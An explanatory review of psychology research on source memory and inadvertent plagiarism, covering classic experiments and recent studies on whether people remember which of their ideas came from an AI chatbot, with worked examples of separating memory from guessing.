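# Whether people can tell which of their ideas came from an AI assistant

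## How people judge where an idea came from, and how this is tested

When someone works out a plan with an AI chatbot, both contribute ideas, and the person may later have to say which ideas came from where. Suppose a café owner spends an hour with a chatbot looking for ways to fill the room on quiet weekday afternoons, and comes away with a plan whose key step is to rent out the back room to language teachers. A week later, a business partner asks whose idea that was. The owner clearly remembers the idea, remembers discussing it, and answers "mine". The owner may be right, but could remember every detail of the idea and still be wrong about who suggested it.

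Psychologists distinguish item memory, which is memory for an idea itself, from source memory, which *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* defines as memory for where, when or how a person acquired a piece of information. According to the same paper, source memory is generally harder than item memory, and poor attention at the time of learning damages it more than it damages recognition. Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, give the example of a person who raves about a new restaurant to the friend who recommended it. They also ask what makes a researcher believe that a sudden insight is new, when it could be the memory of something a colleague said in a hallway.

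People can mistakenly call a chatbot's idea their own (a claiming error) or credit their own idea to the chatbot (a giving-away error). Psychologists have studied claiming errors far more, under the name of inadvertent plagiarism, which means presenting another's idea as one's own, or as new, without knowing it. It is also called cryptomnesia or unconscious plagiarism. Nearly all of the research concerns human partners, though a 2026 experiment applied its methods to a chatbot.

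### How people infer a source

The leading account of source memory is the source monitoring framework. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the framework to explain memory errors ranging from mistaken eyewitness testimony to cryptomnesia. Source monitoring means judging, while remembering, where a memory came from. The framework's central claim is that memories carry no label of their origin, so people work it out from whatever features of the memory come back to them.

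*Monitoring what is real* groups these features into context (place and time), sensory attributes such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and the record of one's own mental operations, such as reasoning. If someone remembers a news story with sound but no pictures, they may conclude that they heard it on the radio. According to Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*, imagined events on average leave less vivid traces of sight, time and place than perceived ones, and more traces of deliberate mental work. But some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so any rule of thumb will sometimes give the wrong answer.

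If the café owner remembers seeing the words on the screen, halfway down a list, that would suggest the idea came from the chatbot. Remembering being stuck for ten minutes and then thinking of a neighbour who teaches Spanish would suggest it was the owner's own. After a week, both kinds of detail may have faded. The idea may still feel familiar and come to mind easily, but this does not show where it came from, because an idea can become familiar whoever thought of it.

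People also use general knowledge to infer a source they can't remember. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of people who attribute a claim to a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics, which they can do without remembering reading it there. This works well unless a source produces something unexpected. Someone who thinks chatbots are good at logistics and poor at local knowledge will credit themselves with suggesting the language teachers, even if the chatbot proposed them.

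Most source judgments are quick. Johnson and Mitchell distinguish these from a slower process in which a person retrieves further facts and reasons from them. For instance, someone who clearly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party will reject that memory after recalling that Frank was out of town. People tend to use the slower process when a mistake would have serious consequences. They make more errors when their attention is divided during learning or testing, when they have little time to judge, and when the sources resemble each other. Resemblance seems likely to be a problem in a chat window, because the user's and the assistant's contributions both appear as text in one place.

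How well people judge an idea's source also depends on what they are doing when the idea comes back to them. *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* (Elliman, 2009), a student research paper that surveys the older experiments, describes a series of 1997 studies by Marsh, Landau and Hicks. People made more source errors while busy with something else, such as devising new solutions to a problem, than when their main task was to judge sources. Time pressure increased the errors, and instructing people to watch carefully where the ideas came from reduced them. So people had some of the information they needed to answer correctly but had not used it.

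People also remember what they produced themselves better than what they heard or read, which is called the generation effect. In *Simulating performance in unconscious plagiarism* (Lange and Hollins, 2017), pairs of people took turns forming letters and other shapes with their bodies. A day later, they correctly recalled more of the actions they had performed than of those they had watched. *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) reports the same advantage from an earlier study in which people and a partner proposed ideas about health and the environment. One explanation is that producing something makes the memory more distinctive.

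The generation effect mainly concerns item memory, but it also bears on source judgments. If people usually remember their own ideas more strongly, they can use the strength of a memory as a clue to its source. Marsh and Bower based a 1993 model on this. In the model, as Elliman summarises it, people apply two cut-offs to the strength of a memory. They judge an idea to be new if it falls below the lower cut-off, their own if it falls above the upper one, and someone else's if it falls between the two. Marsh and Landau tested a consequence of this model in 1995. Half of the participants produced their own solutions first and saw a computer's solutions 20 minutes later, while the other half did the reverse. Under the model, those who produced their own solutions first should claim more of the computer's, because their own had had longer to weaken, and they did.

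Strength cannot be the only clue, though. Lange and Hollins simulated people who judged by strength alone and compared them with the 37 participants who had completed the shapes experiment. The simulation matched the real results when the task was to recall one's own actions, but not when it was to recall the partner's, even after the researchers made the simulated participants withhold whatever came to mind most easily. Real people evidently also used other information about the partner's actions. However, the simulation gave those actions no memory boost, and a small one might have narrowed the gap. In *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas*, a review of two decades of research on inadvertent plagiarism, Gingerich and Sullivan (2013) judge the source monitoring framework the most plausible explanation overall. It can account for the findings on strength, since strength is one of several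 features from which people infer a source.

### The Brown and Murphy experiment

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy introduced a laboratory test of inadvertent plagiarism in 1989, and most later studies follow its three-stage design. In the first stage, members of a group take turns naming examples of a category, such as birds, and try not to repeat what anyone has said. In the second, the recall-own task, each person tries to list only the examples they contributed. Listing another member's example is called a claiming error. In the third, the generate-new task, each person tries to produce further examples that nobody has offered. Offering an old example as new is the error in this task.

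The psychologist Ronald Kellogg, quoted in The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014), reports that in groups of four, 75 percent of participants listed at least one example that was not theirs in the recall-own task, and 70 percent repeated at least one old example in the generate-new task. Nearly all the repeated examples came from other members of the group. Kellogg adds that across the paper's three experiments, plagiarism was more common when people wrote their answers than when they spoke them.

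The error rate is much lower when counted per answer. Summaries of the study usually put it at 3 to 9 percent, and Elliman gives 9 percent for the generate-new task, where errors were most frequent. The two sets of figures are compatible. If a person gives 16 answers and each has a 9 percent chance of being someone else's, the chance of making no errors is 0.91^16, or about 22 percent, so about 78 percent of people would make at least one. Even with a low error rate per idea, most people who work with a partner may therefore claim an idea that isn't theirs at some point.

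Some of these errors may have nothing to do with memory. If one member of a group naming birds says "robin", and another later lists "robin" as their own contribution, the second person may simply have named the first bird that came to mind. To measure how often this would happen, Brown and Murphy gave the tests to people who had never taken part in a group session and scored their answers as if they had. According to Lange and Hollins, these people also made a good many "errors". The real participants exceeded this chance baseline in the recall-own and generate-new tasks and, according to Elliman, even in the opening stage, when they repeated one another within the session. Memory of the others' answers therefore added some errors, but the raw percentages overstate how many.

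Lange and Hollins extended the baseline by simulating participants who remembered nothing and picked actions at random, favouring those that people commonly produce for a given shape. Over 500 runs, the simulated participants made about as many source errors as the real ones. They did not match the real participants' number of correct answers, or the number of answers that nobody had given in the first session. A count of errors therefore cannot by itself show that memory has gone wrong in any particular way. Researchers need to consider the errors together with the correct answers.

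The way Brown and Murphy ran the recall-own task also poses a problem. Hollins and colleagues point out that participants who had contributed four examples had to write down four at the test. Someone who could remember only three still had to fill the last line, perhaps with an answer they knew or suspected was another person's, which would hardly be a sincere mistake about its source.

Later studies dropped the requirement, and the errors persisted. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, asked groups of four students for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a brick or a paper clip, and tested their recall a week later. The students could leave lines blank and were told not to guess. The study was mainly about the effects of thinking of ways to improve someone else's ideas, but the students did no further work on a quarter of the ideas before the test. Of these,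 they correctly recalled an average of 1.41 of their own and wrongly claimed 0.26 from the others, about one wrong for every five right. A second experiment, which also let students leave lines blank, asked for ways to improve the university and student life. The averages were 1.69 and 0.62, closer to one wrong for every three right. The samples were small, at 27 and 29 students, and the experiments used different materials, so the difference between the two ratios means little.

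Offering people money to avoid plagiarism did not eliminate the errors either. In a 2005 study by Stark, Perfect and Newstead, which Elliman describes, errors fell slightly when participants were offered a reward, but 75 percent still made at least one in the recall-own task and 92 percent in the generate-new task, and nobody earned the reward. This is good evidence that the mistakes are mostly unintentional.

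The error rate depends heavily on the material. Marsh and Bower's *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) used word-search puzzles, which participants solved in alternation with a "computer partner", and found substantially more plagiarism than Brown and Murphy had. The 3 to 9 percent figure is best read as the result for one simple task, in which people named things they already knew, and not as an estimate of how often the café owner would be wrong about a business plan.

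### Recall tests and recognition tests

The recall-own task is a recall test because people have to bring the ideas to mind themselves. In a recognition test, the experimenter shows people a list of old and new ideas and asks whether they have come across each one before and, if so, where it came from. The business partner's question to the café owner is like a recognition test because the partner names the idea. Asking the owner to write down everything the owner had contributed would be a recall test.

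Hollins and colleagues explain why recall and recognition tests can give different results. In a recall test, people have to retrieve an idea and then judge its source, and they can make an error at either step, whereas a recognition test requires only the judgment. Recall also favours strong memories, because people leave out ideas that they cannot retrieve or do not trust. A recognition test makes them judge every idea, including those they only faintly remember.

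Another limitation of the recall-own task is that it can reveal claiming errors but not giving-away errors. A claiming error is visible because another person's idea appears in the list, but if one of the owner's own ideas is missing, the owner may have forgotten it, or may remember it and believe it was the chatbot's. Hollins and colleagues argue that the popularity of Brown and Murphy's design left psychology with many examples of people claiming ideas and almost none of people giving them away. To detect both errors, researchers need either a recognition test or a second recall task that asks for the partner's ideas.

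Studies also calculate error rates differently. Recall studies usually divide the number of errors by the number of ideas a person listed, whereas recognition studies divide it by the number of ideas that came from a given source. Suppose a chatbot made 20 suggestions, and a person asked to list their own ideas writes down five, one of which was the chatbot's. The error rate is one fifth by the first method and one twentieth by the second. Both are correct, but readers can easily mistake one for the other if the denominator isn't given.

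### Separating memory from guessing

When people recognise an idea but cannot remember its source, they have to guess, and their guesses can favour one source. Formal models of source monitoring therefore treat remembering the source and guessing it as separate processes. *Source memory for advertisements* cites examples by Batchelder and Riefer and by Bayen and colleagues. A simple version for work with an AI uses two quantities: s, the chance that a person remembers the source of an idea they recognise, and b, the chance that they guess "AI" when they do not remember.

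An AI idea gets the right label in two ways. Either the person remembers its source, with chance s, or fails to remember, with chance 1 − s, and then happens to guess "AI". For the person's own ideas the lucky guess is "mine", which has the chance 1 − b. This gives:

Correct on AI ideas = s + (1 − s)b

Correct on own ideas = s + (1 − s)(1 − b)

The remaining cases are errors. People mistake a share (1 − s)(1 − b) of the AI's ideas for their own, and wrongly attribute a share (1 − s)b of their own ideas to the AI.

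An invented example shows why it matters to separate remembering from guessing. Three users each recognise 50 ideas that came from a chatbot and 50 that were their own. Ana and Ben each remember the source of 40 percent of these ideas. When they don't remember, Ana guesses "AI" 30 percent of the time and Ben 70 percent. Carla remembers the source of 60 percent but almost never guesses "AI" for the rest.

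| User | s | b | AI ideas labelled correctly | Own ideas labelled correctly | Claiming errors | Giving-away errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.4 | 0.3 | 29 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 21 | 9 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.7 | 41 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 9 | 21 |
| Carla | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 18 | 2 |

Ana and Ben remember where ideas came from equally well, but when they guess, Ana is more likely to claim an idea as her own. Carla's memory is better than Ben's, but Carla claims twice as many of the chatbot's ideas as Ben does. A study that reported only how often people claim AI ideas would rank these three people's memories in the wrong order.

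A researcher sees only the labels and must calculate s and b from them. Adding the two formulas cancels b, so the share correct on AI ideas plus the share correct on own ideas equals 1 + s. Ana's source memory, s, is therefore 0.58 + 0.82 − 1 = 0.40. The guessing tendency, b, is the number of giving-away errors divided by the total number of errors. Since 9 of Ana's 30 errors were of this kind, her b is 0.3. Both calculations need results for both kinds of idea, which the recall-own task does not provide.

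The simple version assumes that people remember the source of their own ideas and of the AI's ideas equally well, but the generation effect gives some reason to doubt this. If s differs between the two, there are three unknown quantities and only two results to find them from. Mixing new ideas into the test can help. When a person wrongly recognises a new idea and assigns it a source, there is no true source to remember, so the answer shows how that person guesses. Hollins and colleagues report that a common finding from such tests is that people most often assign these false memories to the other party, which psychologists call the "it-had-to-be-you" effect. The researcher can then use the guessing rate from the new ideas for the old ones too, assuming that people guess about both in the same way.

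When people are unsure where an idea came from, it can be reasonable for them to guess one source more often than another. In a group of four, each member contributes about a quarter of the ideas, so an idea of unknown origin most likely came from someone else. Hollins and colleagues found that, across the experiments of Marsh, Landau and Hicks, participants who had produced a larger share of the ideas claimed more of other people's ideas as their own and attributed fewer of their own to others. A chatbot can easily offer ten suggestions for each one the user types, and a user who remembers this has good reason to guess "AI" when unsure. Experiments that aim to measure a bias therefore often use pairs who contribute equally.

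The formulas apply only to ideas that people recognise. If the café owner no longer recognises the chatbot's suggestion, and a month later thinks of the same thing while planning something else, the idea will seem new and the owner won't ask where it came from. The generate-new task measures this error, but estimates of s and b don't include it.

There are four main competing views of what this means for people who think with AI assistants. The first is that people claim the AI's ideas as their own, as Brown and Murphy's participants claimed one another's. The second is that people credit their own ideas to the AI as readily as they claim the AI's, so their errors show confusion about sources and no particular wish to own the ideas. The third is that people never notice much of the AI's influence, so asking them who had which idea would not reveal it. The fourth is that an idea's origin does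 not matter once a person has considered the idea and endorses it.

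## The case that people take the AI's ideas for their own

People sometimes mistake a human partner's ideas for their own, so there is good reason to expect them to do the same with a chatbot's. A chatbot answers the user's own question in fluent sentences, which the user can paste into a document and start editing at once. A week later, little in the finished text may show which ideas came from the chatbot.

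The main evidence that people take the AI's ideas for their own comes from an experiment by Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Memory Gap*. They had people produce ideas with and without a chatbot, and about a week later asked them which were which. When the chatbot had supplied an idea but the person had written the sentence developing it, people said the idea was their own about 62 percent of the time.

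### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited adults in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. They excluded 16 people who missed the deadline for the second session or did not do the tasks properly, which left 184. Three quarters of them used AI tools at least several times a week.

In the first session, each participant worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans or how students could fairly divide the work on a group essay. For each problem, they entered five ideas, each one to three keywords long. For half of the problems, a chatbot was open beside the answer fields, and participants could fill the fields only with text copied from it. They could delete words from that text but not type new ones. For the other half, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting, so participants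 had to type their own ideas.

Participants then went back through their 40 ideas and wrote a sentence about each, which the researchers call an elaboration. The chatbot was again alternately available and locked. This produced four combinations. In two of them, either the person or the chatbot supplied both the idea and the sentence. The other two were mixed workflows, in which one supplied the idea and the other the sentence. For example, one participant copied the idea "Resilient Infrastructure" from the chatbot and then wrote their own sentence about roads and utilities that can withstand storms. Another thought of "each writes a paragraph" for the group essay, and the chatbot supplied a sentence about dividing the work equally.

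The second session was about six days later. The researchers had not told participants that it would test their memory, and only 18 of the 184 guessed this when asked at the start. Participants saw 60 sentences, each with the problem it addressed. Forty were the elaborations from their first session and 20 were new. For each sentence, participants said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea "on my own" or "with AI support", answered the same question about the text, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Because this is a recognition test, it can detect both claiming errors and giving-away errors.

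### What people got right and wrong

Participants recognised 86.9 percent of the sentences they had worked on. They also said they remembered working on 27 percent of the sentences they had never seen, rising to 39 percent when the sentence concerned a problem they had worked on. This happened even though the researchers had put a distinctive proper name in each of those sentences, as in one about "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp". Familiarity with a topic evidently led some people to think they had done the work.

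The table gives the results for sentences that participants recognised.

| Idea from | Elaboration from | Idea source correct | Elaboration source correct | Confidence about idea | Confidence about elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 | 86.3 |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 | 83.0 |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 | 83.4 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 | 83.4 |

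Participants correctly identified the source of chatbot ideas they had elaborated themselves less than half the time. That is worse than random guessing, so forgetting alone cannot explain their answers, and they must have been biased towards answering "on my own". The opposite error was common in the other mixed workflow, where participants credited the AI with 36 percent of their own ideas.

Zindulka and colleagues also express the drop from 92.4 to 37.7 percent as a 95 percent fall in the odds of a correct answer, a figure that is easy to misread. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. They fell from about 12 to about 0.6, while accuracy fell by about 55 percentage points.

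The percentages in the table are estimates from a statistical model, and they are higher than the raw results. The four figures for elaborations average about 85 percent, but participants gave the correct source for only 72.8 percent of elaborations. The gap is smaller for ideas, at 68 percent against 65.8 percent. This may be partly because this kind of model estimates a typical participant's score, while a few very low scores can pull down a raw average. The paper does not explain the difference, so the contrasts between rows deserve more trust than the exact levels.

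Confidence hardly changed from row to row. People who were right about 38 percent of the time rated their confidence at 80 out of 100, only five points below their rating for work they had done entirely alone. For ideas from all-human work, confidence was about 11 points higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. For chatbot ideas that people had elaborated themselves, it differed by less than one point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the café owner wrote up the plan without the chatbot's help, the business partner would learn very little from the owner's certainty that the language teachers were the owner's idea.

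At the end of the session, participants estimated how many sources they had identified correctly. On average they overestimated by 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for elaborations. These are relative figures, so someone who got 50 of the 60 items right would typically have guessed 56 for ideas. The score also counted unseen sentences that participants correctly rejected, so it is a poor measure of overconfidence in mixed workflows in particular. People who thought they had done well on ideas had not reliably done better than those who thought they had done badly. The University of Bayreuth, where the project was based, concluded that students cannot realistically be expected to disclose the details of their AI use from memory.

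### Remembering and guessing

To separate memory from guessing, Zindulka and colleagues fitted a model that contains the two quantities s and b from the previous section. For ideas, they estimated that people remembered the source of 39 percent of those they recognised (s = 0.39), and guessed "AI" 43 percent of the time when they did not remember (b = 0.43). The formulas then give:

Correct on AI ideas = 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43 = 0.65

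Correct on own ideas = 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.57 = 0.74

In the table, accuracy averages 58.5 percent for the two rows of chatbot ideas and 78.2 percent for the two rows of people's own ideas. The formulas put these averages in the right order and come within seven points of each. But a single pair of values gives one figure for all AI ideas, so the formulas cannot reproduce the separate rows for those ideas, where accuracy ranged from 37.7 to 79.3 percent depending on who had written the sentence. In the researchers' own checks, the model likewise matched average performance well but failed to capture how answers varied together from one solution to the next. They advise treating its values as summaries of average behaviour.

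The formulas are more informative when applied separately to the person's sentences and the chatbot's sentences, with s and b calculated as in the previous section.

| Elaboration from | s | b |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.924 + 0.377 − 1 = 0.30 | 7.6 ÷ (7.6 + 62.3) = 0.11 |
| Chatbot | 0.640 + 0.793 − 1 = 0.43 | 36.0 ÷ (36.0 + 20.7) = 0.63 |

When people could not remember where an idea came from, their guesses varied with who had written the sentence. On these rough figures, they guessed "AI" 11 percent of the time if they had written it themselves and 63 percent of the time if the chatbot had.

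This suggests that much of the 92.4 percent score for all-human work came from guessing, whereas Zindulka and colleagues take it as a sign that memory for sources is best when AI plays no part. If people remembered the source of only 30 percent of the ideas they had elaborated themselves, they got most of the others right by guessing "mine", which was always correct in that row. Someone who remembered nothing and always answered "mine" would score 100 percent there and zero in the row below, where the ideas were the chatbot's.

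Like the formulas, the calculation makes the doubtful assumption that source memory is equally good for both kinds of idea. If people remember their own ideas better, part of the gap between the rows is due to memory, but we can't determine how much from four accuracy figures. Whether a person claims a chatbot's idea because of a biased guess or poor memory, a colleague or an examiner sees the same error.

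The rates in the table can be used to estimate how often people would be wrong when they call an idea their own. Suppose a person has 100 ideas of their own and 100 from a chatbot, and writes up all of them. They would claim 92.4 of their own ideas and 62.3 of the chatbot's, so about 40 percent of the 154.7 ideas they claimed would be the chatbot's. If the chatbot had written up all 200 ideas instead, the person would claim only 84.7 of them, and 20.7 of those, or 24 percent, would be the chatbot's.

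The share also depends on how many ideas the person and the chatbot each contributed. If the chatbot had supplied 150 of the 200 and the person had written up everything, about two thirds of the ideas the person claimed would have come from the chatbot. The figure would be lower if the chatbot's larger contribution led people to guess "AI" more often.

Forty percent is two wrong claims for every three right ones, a higher rate than Perfect and Stark found in groups of students. The difference does not establish that chatbots cause more confusion than people do, because Perfect and Stark used a recall test and took their rates from ideas that nobody had worked on further. Zindulka and colleagues had no condition with a human partner, so their experiment cannot show whether a human's suggestions would have led to fewer errors.

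### Did people remember the idea or infer its source?

The most serious doubt about the result comes from the test, which showed participants the elaboration but not the original keywords. They had to judge the source of the "underlying idea" from that sentence, and a participant who recognised their own writing could have reasoned that the idea was probably theirs too.

This happened even though the idea was still visible. In the researchers' examples, the sentence restates the idea almost word for word, so "Promote eco-friendly materials" becomes a sentence about promoting the use of eco-friendly materials. But participants never saw the idea apart from its wording, which offered a tempting clue. Asked how they had decided, 58 percent mentioned features of the writing, such as tone, grammar, length, or British or American spelling.

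If people could always tell who had written a sentence, and always assumed that the idea came from the same source, they would score 100 percent in the two consistent workflows and zero in the two mixed ones. Participants actually scored 92 and 79 percent in the consistent workflows and 38 and 64 percent in the mixed ones. The difference is large and in the predicted direction, but well short of 100 points, so inferring an idea's source from who wrote the text probably explains much of the error but not all the answers.

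Outside the laboratory, it is often sensible to infer that whoever wrote a sentence also had the idea. In the experiment, the software controlled when the chatbot was available at each stage, so who wrote a sentence was a poor guide to who had the idea. Someone who rereads an old report and has to declare which of its ideas came from an AI is in much the same position as the participants. The café owner, whose partner asks about an idea in conversation, has no sentence to reason from and may do better or worse. Showing participants only the keywords at the test would help to separate the two cases.

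Zindulka and colleagues anticipated the objections that participants could have guessed or relied on clues in the text. Against guessing, they point out that accuracy was well above 50 percent except for chatbot ideas that people had elaborated themselves, where it was well below. They add that people who guess usually feel unsure, whereas these participants' confidence tracked their accuracy in most conditions. This shows that people were not answering at random, but it does not rule out guesses that favor one answer, which can produce a very high score on one kind of idea and a very low score on the other. Confidence also did not track accuracy for ideas in mixed workflows, where the errors were concentrated.

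The researchers also argue against the explanation that people relied on clues in the text. Before asking about a sentence's source, they asked people whether they recognised it, and any use of AI made recognition less likely. The estimated recognition rate was 97.6 percent when the person had supplied both the idea and the text, and 87.9 percent when the chatbot had. The researchers take this as evidence that using AI had weakened the memory itself during the first session, which is plausible and fits the generation effect.

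Zindulka and colleagues also compare the 80 to 90 percent accuracy for elaborations with other studies, in which people identified AI-written text correctly only 50 to 55 percent of the time. They reason that participants relying on style alone should have done equally badly. But people know how they write, so telling their own sentences from a chatbot's is surely easier than judging a stranger's. The participants were also mostly regular AI users, and Zindulka and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, which found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing detect AI text accurately.

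The comparison concerns the source of the text, but a person may correctly remember writing a sentence and, because of that memory, wrongly think that the idea was also theirs.

### Whose idea was it when the user wrote the prompt?

The experiment also depends on how it defines working "with AI". It counted an idea as the chatbot's if the participant had copied it from the chatbot's reply, whatever they had typed beforehand. Suppose a participant working on ocean plastic asks whether shops could charge a deposit on bottles, and the chatbot replies with a list that begins "bottle deposit schemes". The participant copies those words into the answer field and, a week later, says the idea was their own. The experiment scores this as an error, even though the participant had the idea before the chatbot wrote anything.

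The researchers asked participants whether they had come up with the idea on their own or "with AI support", so "on my own" was strictly wrong even for an idea that the participant had put into the prompt. But that mistake is very different from claiming an idea that the chatbot introduced. If most participants simply pasted in the problem and asked for five ideas, such cases would be rare. The researchers stored interaction logs and have made their data public, so others may be able to check how often participants put an idea into the prompt. If it was common, the 62 percent overstates how often people claimed ideas that began with the chatbot.

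### How far the result extends

Zindulka and colleagues tested one model, GPT-4.1-mini, in a chat window beside a form, with one working session and one delay of about a week. They note that other interfaces, such as those that insert suggestions directly into a document, could give different results. A shorter or longer delay, or a warning that people will later have to report their AI use, could also change the results. GPT-4.1-mini is well behind current systems, but it isn't obvious whether a stronger model would lead to more errors or fewer. Its suggestions might be harder to tell from the user's own thinking, or striking enough to remember as the AI's.

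The task was also unlike most real projects. Participants produced 40 short ideas on eight unrelated problems in a little over an hour, and the software switched the chatbot on and off for them. A person who turns to a chatbot after getting stuck may later remember being stuck, which would help them recall where an idea came from. People may also keep better track of ideas they care about. One participant found the questions about ocean plastic easy because they knew the subject well.

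Long projects could equally make the confusion worse. *The AI Memory Gap* did not include repeated revision, in which a person and an AI rewrite each other's text. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, an essay on disclosure by an author who typically revises a manuscript about 20 times, suggests that after many rounds with an AI, writers may no longer be able to pick out their own wording, but it acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence on this yet.

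### Other studies of people's part in AI-assisted work

No one appears to have published a replication of *The AI Memory Gap*. A few other studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to the same question, but none tests as directly whether people remember where their ideas came from.

Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, tested whether people notice, without being prompted, that information comes from an AI. They showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements on simplified screenshots of six websites. Three of the sites, such as ChatGPT, carried AI-generated content, and the other three, such as an encyclopedia, carried human-written content. In a surprise test, participants picked the site where they had seen each statement. The researchers examined the wrong answers because participants who had forgotten the exact site, but remembered that a statement came from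 an AI, should pick another AI site more often than chance would predict.

Participants recognised the statements well but remembered almost nothing about whether each came from an AI or a human. The estimated chance of remembering this was zero for statements from AI sites and 12 percent for those from human sites. Metzger and colleagues caution that participants also remembered almost nothing about the individual websites, so they may have ignored sources altogether. Participants also had no ideas of their own to confuse with the AI's. The study therefore supports only part of the case, that people don't automatically remember that something they read came from an AI.

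Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing authorship in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and interviewed them straight afterwards. Of the 18 ChatGPT users, 15 could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

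That tests item memory, not source memory. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, add that the original paper does not properly explain how it matched quotations to essays, and that ChatGPT's sentences may simply have been more complex. They also calculate that the design needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably.

The interviewers asked ChatGPT users how much of the essay was theirs. Education Week (2025) reports that some claimed full ownership, while nearly everyone who wrote without tools felt the essay was their own. On average, the ChatGPT group reported the least ownership of the three groups, which does not suggest a general tendency to claim the AI's work. Stanković and colleagues point out that the difference between groups may just reflect how much each person wrote. If the ChatGPT users let it do much of the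 writing, they were right to report less ownership.

Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, compared people's impressions of who contributed what with their chat logs. Their tool, CoTrace, uses language models to estimate from a log who introduced each requirement and who carried out the work. Ten frequent AI users planned a trip with a chatbot, rated their own and the chatbot's contributions on a five-point scale, and rated them again after seeing the tool's analysis of their conversation.

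After seeing the analysis, participants lowered the rating of their own part in carrying out the work by an average of 1.8 points, and none raised it. The lower ratings are probably more accurate, because when Kim and colleagues applied the tool to 638 real conversations with chatbots, it attributed at least 96 percent of this kind of work to the AI. But the numbers participants saw may have influenced their second ratings, as the researchers acknowledge, and the size of the change is uncertain because there were only ten participants. Participants gave their first ratings without a week's delay, so any overestimate came more from how they had seen the collaboration from the start than from forgetting.

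The ratings for shaping the goals of the trip, which is closer to having ideas, showed no such pattern. Participants changed the rating of their own contribution by an average of one point, but some raised it and others lowered it, so the overall average rose by only 0.2. They lowered the chatbot's rating by 0.4 on average. Before seeing the analysis, these users had apparently taken too much credit for doing the work but, if anything, slightly too little for setting the goals.

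## The case that people give credit away as readily as they take it

Participants in *The AI Memory Gap* took credit for the chatbot's ideas, but they also credited it with many of their own. In 2016, Hollins and colleagues argued from experiments with human partners that people confuse sources in both directions. In their view, errors of giving credit away seem rare only because the recall-own task cannot detect them.

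Public accusations of plagiarism are common, but Hollins and colleagues knew of no reported case of an artist or writer accidentally crediting their own work to someone else. This is weak evidence that the mistake is rare, because people who receive undeserved credit have no reason to complain, unlike those whose ideas are claimed by someone else.

### Recalling a partner's ideas

Hollins and colleagues had people work in pairs, kept the turn-taking from the Brown and Murphy design, and added a task in which people recalled their partner's answers. In the first experiment, 40 students took turns giving words that began with two set letters, such as BE or ST, until each had given six words for each of eight beginnings. After three minutes of Sudoku, they listed their own words for four of the beginnings and their partner's for the other four. They recalled an average of 10.5 of their own words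 and wrongly included 0.95 of their partner's. When they tried to recall their partner's words, they got 4.95 right and wrongly included 1.63 of their own.

The later experiments used categories such as fruit or kitchen utensils and tested people after a day or a week. In Experiment 2a, each person recalled either their own answers or their partner's. In Experiment 2b, people sorted everything they remembered into two columns, one for each source. Experiment 3 was like 2a, except that people also had a separate column where they wrote down anything else that came to mind.

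| Experiment | Delay | Wrong-source answers in own list | Wrong-source answers in partner's list | Partner's ideas claimed | Own ideas given away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 minutes | 6.5% | 17.4% | 16.9% | 11.3% |
| 2a | 1 day | 5.7% | 16.3% | 9.0% | 13.6% |
| 2a | 1 week | 13.4% | 30.6% | 24.3% | 27.3% |
| 2b | 1 day | 6.1% | 7.5% | 9.4% | 6.3% |
| 2b | 1 week | 12.1% | 19.4% | 22.1% | 17.2% |
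| 3 | 1 day | 5.2% | 12.7% | 7.1% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 1 week | 16.0% | 23.7% | 24.0% | 24.8% |

The two columns on lists give errors as a share of everything a person wrote in that list. By this measure, lists of the partner's ideas were always less accurate than lists of people's own ideas. The last two columns give the share of each source's recalled ideas that ended up in the wrong list, and they show no consistent direction. The partner's ideas were misplaced more often in Experiments 1 and 2b, and people's own ideas were misplaced more often in 2a and 3. Hollins and colleagues could test the difference statistically only in 1 and 2b, where the same people recalled ideas from both sources, and found no reliable bias in either.

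The two counts differ because people remember their own ideas better. A list of one's own ideas contains many correct answers, so errors make up a smaller share of it. A list of the partner's ideas contains fewer correct answers, and people remember more of their own ideas that they could include by mistake. If chatbots resemble human partners, the café owner's list of the chatbot's suggestions would contain a larger share of mistakes than a list of the owner's own. But any one idea the owner remembered would be about as likely to be credited to the wrong party whether the owner or the chatbot had thought of it. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that people give credit away as readily as they take it than the claim that they give it away more readily.

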